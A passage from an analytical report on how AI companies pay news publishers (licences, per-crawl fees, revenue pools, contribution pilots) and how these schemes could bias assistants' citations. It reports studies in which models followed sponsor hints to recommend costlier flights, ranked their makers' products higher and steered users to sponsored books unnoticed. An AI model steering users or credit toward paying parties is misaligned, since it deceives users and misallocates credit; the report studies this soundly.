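Sentences that cite only some of their sources are the closest thing here to a measurement of under-citing. The component that wrote each sentence had the missing citations in its input but left them out. When the researchers gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes, recall on a set of 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. This is consistent with citations getting lost between components, although the margins of error are about as large as the gain.

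Hirsch and colleagues still use matching text to infer what a component relied on. A judge model searches the component's input for passages that support the sentence, and it can find one whether or not the component used it. The main results also come from a small sample of 20 questions per system, and the automatic labels matched human judgements on 76% of the 50 sentences that people checked.

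Neither of these studies removes a page to see whether the report changes. The planting results come from Command R+, a 2024 model, and models with 7 billion parameters, and the removal results for passages come from similarly small models. In experiments on current OpenAI models, changing the order and formatting of pages shifted the citations, but the experiments did not establish which page had informed the answer. None of these studies gives the share of citations that credit the wrong source in ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity as the public uses them today.

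## What exactly are publishers paid for?

Most of the schemes that AI companies have set up so far pay publishers for events other than citations, such as a crawler's visit or a judgement that a page helped to produce the answer. Under these schemes, a misplaced citation doesn't cost the publisher any money.

The payment trigger is the event that earns a publisher money. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about a new flood barrier. In one month, an AI company's crawler copies it twice, the company's search returns it for 1,000 questions, and the model reads it for 400 of them. The assistant cites the article in 150 answers, and 10 readers click through to the newspaper's site. Most schemes base payment on only one of these numbers.

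### A fixed fee

The largest known payments are for flat licences, under which an AI company pays a publisher a fixed amount to use its articles over a set period. According to Fortune, the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp are among the publishers with fixed-fee licensing deals with OpenAI. The News Corp deal is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, an article about a guide from Prebid, which makes widely used ad-auction software.

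Under a flat licence, the newspaper would receive the same fee whether ChatGPT cited its flood article 150 times or never. Nobody has to count citations, and an unfaithful citation doesn't change the payment while the contract lasts. The contracts are mostly private, though, so some may include a fee that varies with use.

Few publishers can get such a deal. Parallel (2026), a company that sells web search tools for AI agents, complains that flat fees go only to content owners with enough scale "to get a meeting". Parallel has an interest in criticizing these deals because it sells an alternative, but Rijo also reports that direct deals go mostly to the largest groups.

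Google has licences of its own, and they reach many more publications. Erickson, in *Google's ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, describes three news programmes:

- Extended News Previews pays more than 5,500 European publications for the display of their content in Search, including its AI features.
- Google News Showcase pays more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries.
- The News AI pilot pays for extra content rights and special delivery methods, and includes more than 200 publications.

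Erickson, a Google vice president, doesn't say how much Google pays publishers or whether a publication earns more when Google displays it more often. If it does, these programmes are closer to payment for appearances than to a flat licence.

### A price per crawl

Cloudflare, which says its network carries traffic for more than 20% of the web, launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. In the system described in Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), the site owner sets a price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. A crawler requests the price and accepts it through the headers sent with every web request. Cloudflare then bills the AI company and pays the publisher.

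The minimum price is $0.001 per page, and publishers can charge different prices for different content. Rijo calculates that a million paid fetches at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. The flood article's two crawls would earn $0.002 at that price.

That sum would stay the same however many answers used the stored copy, but it could rise if the assistant fetched the page live for each question. PPC Land lists ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI program that makes such live visits, among the crawlers that Pay Per Crawl covers. If that program fetched the flood article for all 400 answers that read it, and OpenAI paid the minimum each time, the newspaper would earn 40 cents. So a fee per crawl can work much like a fee per reading when the assistant fetches pages live.

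Cloudflare itself came to see the crawl as a poor unit of value. Conroy points out in *Making AI search smarter* that a crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly without using it in any. Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. If every crawl cost the same, more than half of the fees from these bots would pay for text the AI company already had.

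With Pay Per Crawl, a publisher can compare each charge with a request in its own server logs. But in November 2026, 16 months after the launch, the service was still in closed beta, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that pays through it. Amazon Web Services offers a similar charge per request, which crawlers pay in stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar).

### An appearance in search results

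In July 2026 Cloudflare began turning Pay Per Crawl into a broader system called Pay Per Use. One of its first two experiments is with Ceramic.ai, a search company that pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. Ceramic calls this "pay-per-query".

Ceramic pays for appearances in search results, according to Conroy and two PPC Land articles. The headlines of those articles describe Cloudflare's payouts differently, one as tied to citations and the other as paid per answer.

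The difference is large, because assistants cite only a fraction of what they retrieve. The flood article would earn 1,000 payments for its appearances, although only 150 answers cited it. A company paying for appearances would pay for three to ten pages for every one it cited, at the ratios Jiang and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT. Ceramic's search may return more or fewer pages than ChatGPT's, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

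Conroy argues that payment should be based on the outcome rather than the crawl or the click. A page appears in search results before the model starts writing its answer, and the model may never read it, so an appearance is not yet an outcome. It does show that the page was a candidate source for a real question.

Ceramic counts the appearances. Publishers who opt in can see the top queries that led to their pages, the snippets that appeared and their average position in the results. Cloudflare calls the arrangement an experiment, and its announcement doesn't include Ceramic's rate per appearance.

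Pay Per Use as a whole entered beta on 30 September 2026. Under the terms in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the billing and payouts. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) likewise describes payment for the uses "that buyers report". This is a change from Pay Per Crawl, where Cloudflare can count crawler visits itself. Cloudflare presumably can't see what an AI company does with a page after crawling it.

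The meaning of "use" varies here too. The Prebid guide gives summarising and displaying a page as examples, and Cloudflare lets each buyer bring its own payment model. A buyer could therefore pay per citation through Pay Per Use, but neither of the two partners Cloudflare named in July does.

### A purchase on demand

The other July partner, You.com, lets an AI agent buy a specific piece of premium content when it needs it, with no commitment in advance. The publisher is paid when the agent buys the content, so if an agent bought the flood article and then left it out of the answer, the newspaper would presumably keep the money.

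Sales are easier to count than uses because the seller takes part in each sale. It is unclear whether many agents will pay, and Conroy gives no prices or sales figures for the You.com experiment.

Cloudflare has also built the Monetization Gateway, a more general payment system that charges agents for each request. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai and Stocktwits, a social network for investors, among the first sellers. They charge agents for access to software tools and data connections, so the product is not mainly a way to pay newspapers, but it shows how agents could make purchases.

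### Citations, visits and agent tasks

Perplexity's Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, comes closest to paying for citations. Comet is Perplexity's web browser, which has a built-in AI assistant. When the company announced the subscription in August 2025, it promised participating publishers 80% of the revenue and set aside $42.5 million to start with.

Three events earn a publisher a share, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*:

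- a person browsing with Comet visits the publisher's site
- Comet cites the publisher's content in answer to a search
- Comet's assistant uses the content to complete a task

Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* describes the measure less specifically than Digiday does, as the volume of traffic each publisher's content drives. Digiday's account accompanies an interview with Jessica Chan, then Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships.

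Even here, a citation has no fixed price. The publishers share a pool, so if everyone's citations doubled and the pool didn't grow, nobody would earn more. The split also depends on how Perplexity weighs the three events. Suppose the newspaper has 150 citations and 10 visits, while a magazine has 50 citations and 110 visits. If each event counts equally, they receive the same amount. If a visit counts as much as five citations, the newspaper has 200 points and the magazine has 600, so the newspaper receives a quarter of the money despite having three times as many citations. When Digiday asked whether some events count for more than others, Chan indicated that they do but kept the details for partners.

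The reports also differ on what the 80% applies to. Axios reports that the initial $42.5 million came from sales of Comet Plus and of Perplexity's more expensive Pro and Max subscriptions, and that publishers would later receive 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus alone. Digiday reports that Perplexity pools revenue from all three subscriptions and gives publishers 80% of the total, which would pay them much more. If Axios is right, each $5 Comet Plus subscription produces $4 a month for publishers, and Perplexity would need about 885,000 subscribers for a full year to match the initial $42.5 million.

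It is unclear whether Comet Plus still pays publishers, and no payout total appears to be public. Comet was available in September 2026, when Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* that Perplexity had started charging credits for the assistant's control of the browser, but this doesn't show that the publisher programme continues. Perplexity also had an older programme that shared advertising revenue with dozens of publishers. Chan confirmed in 2025 that Perplexity had sent cheques, but declined to disclose the amounts, describing the total as "not a humongous number yet".

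### A contribution that the payer judges

Google's AI contribution pilot is designed not to pay publishers for many citations. It covers AI Overviews, the Gemini app and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI*, quotes Google's help document for participants. A page can earn money when it "contributes significantly" to the creation of a response. Once Google's AI has generated the response, a page earns nothing for being used to confirm a fact or for being linked.

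This is close to the causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, so a publisher would earn nothing for a post-rationalised citation. The quoted definition doesn't require a link, so a publisher could in principle be paid for a page that shaped an answer without being cited. Google might pay for some of the 250 or more answers that didn't cite the flood article, but not for some of the 150 that did.

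Google decides which contributions are significant, and participants see a monthly earnings figure without an explanation of how Google calculated it. The pilot could therefore follow its written definition closely or substitute a measure that is easier to compute, possibly one that includes citations.

In *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, Schwartz (2026) suggests that payments depend on contributions "such as what Google cites". In *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*, Rijo (2026) finds such descriptions hard to reconcile with the help document. This seems right, since the document specifically excludes links that Google adds afterwards.

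The known payouts come from The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*, which published them in September 2026 and relied on people familiar with the programme. They vary enormously:

- One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year.
- Another, which joined a few months before the report, had earned about $50,000 to $60,000.
- Smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

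For several small and midsize sites, the payments came to less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Some coverage reported this figure as the average for the whole pilot, which Rijo shows can't be right. The top earner's $1 million would be 0.1% of its advertising revenue only if that revenue were $1 billion, and The Information reported that the payments made up a larger share of that publisher's income. Sites on niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Several larger publishers have declined to join because they hope for a better offer.

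The pilot is also narrower than its potential reach suggests. According to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, Google describes it as an early-stage learning pilot, and publishers can leave at any time. In testimony to British lawmakers, the company said it would pay for access to content but not for training on it. Digiday reported that Google was also unwilling to define AI Overviews as a use of journalism it should pay for. The pilot does pay for contributions to AI Overviews, so Google's position is less absolute in practice, but an optional pilot doesn't commit it to paying everyone whose work it uses.

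Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace also promises to pay publishers for value, but Microsoft gives less detail about what that means. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) announced in February that publishers will be paid based on "delivered value". Publishers set the terms of their licences, and AI companies choose which content to use in their answers. Microsoft then reports to publishers on how buyers have used and valued their work. It designed the marketplace with several large American publishers, including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and People Inc.

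Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* describes the marketplace as a way to compensate publishers for citations. The marketplace may work that way, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't equate delivered value with a citation. A licensed article could deliver value by correcting an answer about a drug interaction even if Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, linked to a different page.

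Microsoft runs the marketplace and reports the usage, and because its Copilot was the first buyer, it also pays for much of that usage. Yahoo was joining as another buyer in February, and Microsoft was in talks with other AI companies in April. Microsoft plans to charge a technology fee but take no cut of the transactions. The marketplace was still a pilot in February, and the announcement that month gave no prices or payouts.

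### An estimated Shapley value

Parallel describes its payment method more specifically than Google or Microsoft. In May 2026 the company, run by former Twitter chief executive Parag Agrawal, launched Index, a platform that pays publishers according to each source's estimated Shapley value rather than per citation. The Shapley value is the average amount a source contributes across all the orders in which the sources could be added. A source that is hard to replace earns more than one that repeats what others say.

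The payment also depends on the value of the agent's work. Suppose the flood article contributes a tenth of the result in two tasks, an insurer's report on flood risk and a tourist's question about riverside walks. The newspaper should earn more from the insurer's report, even though the article's share is the same. Parallel doesn't explain in its announcement how it values each task, so the article's Shapley value wouldn't be enough to predict the payment.

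The source of the money isn't entirely clear either. Fortune, a member of the programme, discloses that Parallel shares advertising revenue with publications when AI agents use their content. Parallel's announcement doesn't mention advertising and ties payment to the value of the work. Both could be true if the money comes from advertising and is divided according to the estimates, but neither source says so.

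Launch partners include The Atlantic, the press-release distributor PR Newswire, the financial data company PitchBook and several independent newsletter writers. Index initially covers only agents that use Parallel's tools, and Parallel makes the estimates. Any site owner can look up how those agents use its pages, but at launch Parallel had not yet opened paid participation to every publisher. No payout figures appear to be public.

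### Who counts?

The AI company tends to count the events that trigger payment when they happen inside its own system, as retrieval and reading do. A crawl or a sale involves the publisher's system too and can leave a record there. A citation is visible to the person who asked the question, but the publisher can't see every answer, so it has to rely on the AI company's total.

The payer does the counting in Ceramic's experiment, Comet Plus, Google's pilot and Index. Microsoft also does its own counting when Copilot is the buyer. Other buyers in Pay Per Use report their own usage to Cloudflare. A payer may count accurately, but its count determines how much it owes.

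Comet Plus is the only scheme known to base payments directly on citations, and it combines them with visits and agent tasks. Under the other schemes, most of the misplaced citations that researchers have found would therefore not directly send a payment to the wrong publisher. They could still do so indirectly if a company used citations to estimate a publisher's value or contribution.

| Scheme | Payment trigger | Who counts | Known sums | Status in 2026 |
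|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flat licences | Contract | No count needed for a fixed fee | News Corp: reportedly over $250m in five years | Signed with several large publishers |
| Pay Per Crawl | Crawler fetches a page | Cloudflare; publishers can check their logs | At least $0.001 per fetch | Closed beta |
| Ceramic.ai, through Pay Per Use | Page appears in search results | Ceramic | None known | Experiment announced in July |
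| You.com, through Pay Per Use | Agent buys content | Buyer and seller can record the sale | None known | Experiment announced in July |
| Comet Plus | Visit, citation or agent task | Perplexity | $42.5m set aside; payouts unknown | Unclear |
| AI contribution pilot | Significant contribution to an answer | Google | From under $1,000 over several months to over $1m a year | Pilot with about 100 publishers |
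| Publisher Content Marketplace | "Delivered value" | Microsoft | None known | Pilot |
| Index | Estimated Shapley value and value of the task | Parallel | None known | Launched in May |

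## Which way does payment push the citations?

Depending on the contract, the company that runs an assistant (the operator) may gain by citing a paying partner more often, gain by citing it less often, or have no reason to prefer either. Suppose a newspaper has a contract with the operator and a city council does not, and both publish the height of a new flood barrier. If the assistant states the height, a link to either page would support it. The incentives below are inferences from the terms of each contract, and an operator may never act on them.

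### A fee for each citation

If the operator pays the newspaper one cent per citation, it saves a cent by linking to the council's page instead or by leaving the sentence without a link. At 100 million partner citations a month, the operator would owe $1 million, and moving 30% of them to free pages would save $300,000. Citation precision and recall would stay the same, because the link to the council is also correct. The risk is under-citing, or giving the partner less credit than its influence on the answers warrants.

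An exclusive investigation has no free equivalent, so the operator can't replace it with a free source without weakening the answer. But the operator can still use the article and omit the link, which avoids the fee and leaves the answer just as good.

According to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue*, Perplexity's older advertising programme paid partners roughly by the number of their pages an answer cited. A partner earned a share of the revenue from the accompanying advertisement when the answer cited one of its pages, and double that share when it cited two. Perplexity also capped the publishers' total for each answer, reportedly at 25% of the revenue. The rate per page was private, but if it was 10%, then on an answer that earned $1, one partner page would cost Perplexity 10 cents, two would cost 20, and three would cost 25 because of the cap. A fourth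 would cost nothing extra, and the partners would split the same 25 cents four ways. So Perplexity had a financial reason to avoid partner citations only until the answer reached the cap.

Economists have studied the same incentive in music streaming, where a service pays a royalty per play while its subscribers pay a flat fee. Bourreau and Gaudin's *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (2018) models a monopoly service with two content providers. Subscribers' ideal mixes are spread evenly, from only one provider's content to only the other's. When one provider charges less, the service recommends more of that provider's content than subscribers want, and lowers the subscription price enough to keep them.

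Their assumptions determine how far the service goes. Let *d* be the difference between the two royalties. A mix that is off by a share *b* costs a subscriber *tb*², where *t* measures how much people mind. Shifting the mixes by *b* therefore forces a price cut of *tb*². It also lowers the expensive provider's average share from 1/2 to (1 − *b*)²/2, since no one's share can fall below zero. The royalty saving minus the price cut is largest when

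*b* = *d* / (*d* + 2*t*).

When *d* is $2 and *t* is $4, *b* is 0.2. Someone who wants half of their music from the expensive provider gets 30%. The service cuts its price by 16 cents per subscriber and saves 36 cents in royalties.

Readers probably care less about which sources are cited than listeners do about which songs are played. A listener hears the wrong mix, but a reader who wants the height of a flood barrier may not care whose page the link opens. As *t* approaches zero in the model, *b* approaches 1, and the service drops the expensive content altogether. The model fits assistants only loosely, since it has one seller and no rivals, but it suggests that bias could be stronger in citations than in music.

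Listeners may not mind much when a service favors recordings based on who owns them. Bourreau and Gaudin report that total listening time barely changed in experiments where Pandora, an online radio company, played recordings more or less often depending on their owner.

Pandora also shows that a fee per use can lead a company to favour a partner. In 2014 it agreed to play more music from Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, in exchange for lower royalty rates. The more Merlin recordings it played, the lower its effective rate. An AI company could sign a similar contract with a volume discount on citations. The partner would then cost less than other paid sources, but still more than the council's free page.

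### A fixed pool

Now suppose a subscription brings in $1,000,000 and the operator shares 80% of it, the proportion Perplexity promised for Comet Plus. To keep the arithmetic simple, the partners split the $800,000 solely in proportion to their citations. One partner receives 5,000 extra citations.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| This partner's citations | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| All partners' citations | 100,000 | 105,000 |
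| This partner's payment | $160,000 | $190,476 |
| Other partners' payments | $640,000 | $609,524 |
| Operator's share | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The partner gains $30,476, all of it from the other partners. The operator pays the same total either way, so it saves nothing by citing the council instead of the newspaper. Its interest in the subscription revenue gives it a reason to cite whatever its subscribers find most useful.

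A pool does, however, let the operator favour one partner at the others' expense. If a large publisher threatened to leave, the operator could raise that publisher's payment by citing it more, without spending any more itself. The other partners would have a reason to object, but they might not notice. The payment to a small magazine with 1,000 citations would fall from $8,000 to $7,619, which the magazine could easily mistake for an ordinary monthly fluctuation.

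Payment pools may spread beyond Perplexity. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo has joined the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search. If the collective divides a fixed sum by share of use, the same arithmetic applies to its payments.

### A flat fee with promised visibility

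An operator might instead pay the newspaper a fixed sum for two years and promise to feature its journalism prominently. Extra citations then cost the operator nothing and help it keep its promise. A publisher that gains readers and recognition from the assistant may also accept a smaller fee at renewal. The risk is that the assistant gives the newspaper more credit than its influence on the answer warrants. The reader might get a link to the newspaper's summary when the council's own specification would have been better.

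This incentive weakens if the operator doesn't expect to renew. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports that large licensing deals seem to be slowing and that one publishing executive said talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Some operators may also care more about avoiding a lawsuit than about displaying the content. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) notes that the publishers with direct deals are typically the ones most able to sue. A flat fee with no promise of visibility and no prospect of renewal gives the operator no financial reason to shift citations toward or away from the publisher.

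When payment depends on judged contribution, as in Google's pilot, moving a link doesn't change what the operator owes. The operator would save money by retrieving free pages instead of paid ones, or by judging the paid pages' contributions to be smaller. Retrieving different pages can change the answer itself, so this payment rule may influence the answer's text instead of its links.

### Where a citation can move

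Commercial pressure could enter at six points between the web and the reader's screen. The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Point | A change that would favour partners | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Copy partners' sites more completely and more often | Answer and credit |
| Ranking | Move partners' pages up the list of results | Answer and credit |
| System prompt | Tell the model to prefer partners when sources are equally good | Mostly credit, sometimes the answer |
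| Training reward | Score answers higher when they cite partners | Answer and credit |
| Link selection | Pick the partner's page from those that support a finished sentence | Credit only |
| Display | Show partners' links first and put the rest behind a button | Visibility of the credit |

The reverse of each change would reduce what an operator owes under a fee per citation.

The ranking probably has the most influence on citations. Chen and Koudas found that an assistant's own retrieval explained much more of the repeatable variation in citations than the pages' properties did. ChatGPT's searches also ranked pages in a different order from Google's or Bing's, so an outsider can't detect favoritism by comparing the results with those of an ordinary search engine. An assistant may also buy its search results from another company, whose commercial interests could then affect the ranking too.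 Pachal points out that the two have different interests, since an app wants to pay only for the content it uses in an answer, while the owner of an index benefits from having as much content as possible.

There is good experimental evidence about the effect of the system prompt, although it comes from shopping. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that they prioritise certain sponsoring airlines. Each user had two suitable flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the same suggestion can have very different effects in different assistants.

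A model that follows such a hint when doing so leaves the user worse off would presumably also follow one when choosing between two equally good links, where the user loses almost nothing. This is an extrapolation, because Wu and colleagues tested recommendations, not citations.

Training is harder to inspect than a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. If the score included revenue, the model could learn to prefer profitable sources even if no instruction mentioned them. Commercial bias can also arise unintentionally. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from several companies to rank AI products and compared the rankings with benchmark results. On average, the models ranked their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmark results justified.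 This might come from deliberate training or from training text in which the company praises itself.

Link selection is the easiest stage at which to change who gets credit without anyone noticing. When a separate step attaches links to finished sentences, a company can change which sources that step prefers without changing the answer's text. Under a fee per citation or a payment pool, this would change who gets paid, and readers would see nothing wrong unless they opened the links. Companies already seem to have considerable control at this stage, judging by the differences between models that Strauss and colleagues measured.

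Changes to the display affect payment only if the contract counts visible links and not every page attached to a reference.

### Favouring and drift

An operator can favour partners deliberately, for example by writing a preference into the ranking. Pandora's experiments were deliberate, and so is an Amazon practice that Bourreau and Gaudin describe: when a customer qualifies for two promotional emails, Amazon sends the one that earns more on average.

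Citations can also drift away from paid partners without anyone deciding to cut them. Companies constantly run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Suppose an operator that pays per citation tests a new link layout that happens to produce slightly fewer partner citations. Payouts fall, profit rises and the team keeps the layout, perhaps without checking which sources lost citations. Twenty such changes, each reducing partner citations by 2%, would together reduce them by about a third.

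The test can't distinguish a better product from a bias. Liu (2026) makes this point in *TourMart* about travel assistants, whose operators earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. A message that leads a traveller to make a poor but profitable booking raises sales just as a well-matched recommendation does.

Liu proposes comparing the operator's message with a plain factual one while holding the traveller and the offer fixed. In a simulation with 143 borderline cases, a message written by a model given information about the commissions raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, a net difference of 11 cases. The travellers were also language models, and Liu chose cases where a message could change the decision, so the figure is weak evidence about real bookings.

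The history of video recommendations shows how hard it can be, even in hindsight, to tell whether a change was made to serve users or to earn more money. YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on how often people clicked, and the industry later moved to how long they watched. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two explanations, both of which may be true. Watch time was a better guide to what viewers valued, because counting clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. It also brought in more advertising revenue.

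Drift towards under-citing is also more likely than drift towards over-citing. A test lasting a few weeks can measure the savings from fewer paid citations, if the team subtracts payouts from revenue, but it can't measure whether a publisher will renew a flat licence in two years. Under-citing could therefore develop gradually through ordinary testing, while over-citing would usually require someone to set a target for partners' visibility. In a pool, payouts don't depend on the number of citations, so tests would find no saving. This is an inference from how such tests work, and operators don't publish enough about theirs to confirm it.

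### Measured and unmeasured work

The general theory behind drift comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for a measured task, the worker puts more effort into it, some of it taken from the other tasks. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but of lower quality, or worn-out machines. Teachers paid by test results may do less to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.

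An assistant's operator measures revenue and payouts precisely, but faithful citing goes unmeasured because correctness scores don't capture it. The theory predicts that stronger rewards for profit will draw effort away from faithful citing. Similarly, a fee per citation rewards publishers for getting cited rather than for good reporting.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best response can be a fixed wage, independent of measured results. They suggest that this may be why a newspaper pays a freelancer by the word but gives a staff reporter a salary. The equivalent here is a flat licence fee with no visibility target. It removes the incentive to distort citations but gives the operator no reason to improve them, so it works only if the operator would cite reasonably well anyway.

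They also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. An operator could similarly keep its contracts from the staff and software that choose links, so that they couldn't deliberately favour partners. Drift could still continue if the company approved each new version according to total profit.

The analogy is limited because a teacher's time is finite, while software can often be both profitable and faithful. The two goals conflict mainly when several pages would support the same sentence and only some of them cost money, as with the flood barrier.

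### Search engines had this problem first

Bourreau and Gaudin cite several economic models in which a search engine that is free to users biases its results towards certain sites because it earns advertising revenue there. The engine can't compensate users with a lower price, as a streaming service can, so the risk of losing them limits the bias.

Self-preferencing means that a platform favours its own offers over those of competitors. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) warns against inferring it from prominence alone, because the platform's own offer may be cheaper or better. The same warning applies to publishers with contracts. Many of them are large and well known, and an assistant might cite them often without any payment. A licence may also give the model the full text of articles that it could otherwise see only in part, and this fuller access may justify the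 extra citations.

### What pushes back

An operator that lets payment influence its citations risks losing its users' trust. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which an advertising label on a product that users had asked for made them trust the AI less, because it seemed less neutral. This result gives an operator a reason to keep commercial influence out of its answers, but also a reason to hide that influence, since the label caused the loss of trust.

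People often don't notice that an assistant is steering them toward sponsored products unless someone tells them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 participants choose a book through either a search engine or a conversational assistant. According to Liu's summary, participants chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with the search engine and 61% of the time with the assistant, and most didn't detect the steering.

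Users who suspect a bias can sometimes avoid it. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment on ten open models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A table puts the two prices side by side, but a reader checking a citation can't ask for anything that would show which page informed a sentence.

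Competition helps if users can recognise better citations and switch to the assistant that provides them. Users are more likely to notice a worse answer than a worse citation, so competition probably restrains changes to the ranking more than changes to the links. Licensing could also weaken competition. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that a firm with richer data can extend its lead, leaving new rivals without the users or content they need to catch up.

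Over-citing and under-citing partners carry different legal risks. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective without disclosing that payment affected it. An operator that over-cites partners in return for a cheaper licence might fall under that rule. One that under-cites them to save fees has taken no payment for placement, so it would more likely face a breach-of-contract claim from a partner.

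Operators also need publishers to stay in business, since an assistant can't report news that nobody has gathered. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026), a theoretical model of how AI search affects its sources, considers remedies a search company could adopt by itself, including prominent citations and a guaranteed minimum of visits to the sites it uses. A company that did this would bear the cost alone while its competitors benefited from the same journalism, which may explain why few do it. Brookings argues that AI companies have a direct interest in the survival of their sources, but that the market doesn't reflect that interest.

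Partners have the most to gain from accurate credit, because a correct link brings them visits and recognition on top of any fee. Undeserved citations can hurt them, since readers may blame a newspaper for an error when an assistant cites it for something it never reported. Some partners can also retaliate by blocking bots. Pachal reports that People Inc. blocks all but 38 of the tens of thousands of bots that try to copy its sites each day. But a partner can't object to wrong citations it doesn't know about, and Brookings found that even publishers negotiating direct deals can't see how often AI companies use their work.

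## Do assistants cite their paying partners more?

In several counts, ChatGPT cites publishers that have licensing deals with OpenAI more than it cites other news publishers. The deals may not be the reason, because well-known publishers are more likely to get deals and would attract many citations anyway. In the available data, Google's and Perplexity's assistants show no similar lead for their own partners.

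### Citations per page

The largest count, OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), covers 129.3 million citations that seven AI search products gave in June 2026. The two companies matched the cited sites against 91 licensing deals covering 314 publisher domains. On ChatGPT, a cited news page from an OpenAI partner received 10.2 citations on average, 48% more than the 6.9 for a page from a publisher with no deal.

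Both companies sell services related to brand visibility: OtterlyAI tracks how brands appear in AI answers, and Press Ranger helps PR teams pitch to journalists. In their study, they describe the findings as "association, not causation", but in their press release (Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, 2026), Press Ranger's founder assumes that OpenAI's deals "pay off on ChatGPT".

The 48% covers only pages with at least one citation, so it can't show whether ChatGPT is more likely to cite a partner's article at all. The difference also isn't specific to ChatGPT; the study reports a similar one across all seven products. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of the partners' citations and 32.4% of the unlicensed publishers', which is enough to estimate rates for the other six.

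| Citations per cited news page | ChatGPT | All seven products | The other six (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers with an OpenAI deal | 10.2 | 10.7 | about 11.5 |
| Publishers with no deal | 6.9 | 7.3 | about 7.5 |
| Difference | 48% | 46% | about 53% |

The figures in the last column are correct if the combined average counts a page once for each product that cites it, as the study's total does. In that case, pages from OpenAI's partners lead by at least as much on products that OpenAI doesn't run as on its own, so the headline figure is no evidence that OpenAI favours them.

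Publishers that signed only with OpenAI provide better evidence. ChatGPT gave their pages 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages, while the other products gave them only 45% more. If the 45% reflects how useful these publishers are to any assistant, ChatGPT still cites their pages about 46% more than their usefulness would predict (2.12 / 1.45 = 1.46). There may be few such publishers, since most large ones signed with several companies.

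By the same calculation, the partners depend heavily on ChatGPT mainly because it cites more of their pages, not because it cites each page more often.

Publishers that signed only with Perplexity did 6 percentage points better there than elsewhere, while those that signed only with Google did no better on Google's products. But a list of licensing deals may miss some of the publishers that Google pays through its news programmes and its contribution pilot. If the "no deal" group includes some of them, the comparison is partly among paid publishers.

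### The same outlets in rival assistants

BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations* reports that 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations went to OpenAI's partners. Its sample contains about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products. The Associated Press, which BuzzStream counts as Google's only partner, received 0.77% of the citations in Google's products. BuzzStream sells software for digital PR, but the study's author, Vince Nero, argues against his industry's habit of pitching to partners. He points out that OpenAI had 17 partners and Google had one in March 2026, and that seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the whole study belonged to OpenAI's partners.

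Nero's other argument, that the deals mostly supply training data and so wouldn't affect live search, is weaker because some deals explicitly cover search. OpenAI (2025) announced that under its deal with *The Washington Post*, ChatGPT would show summaries, quotes and links to the newspaper's reporting.

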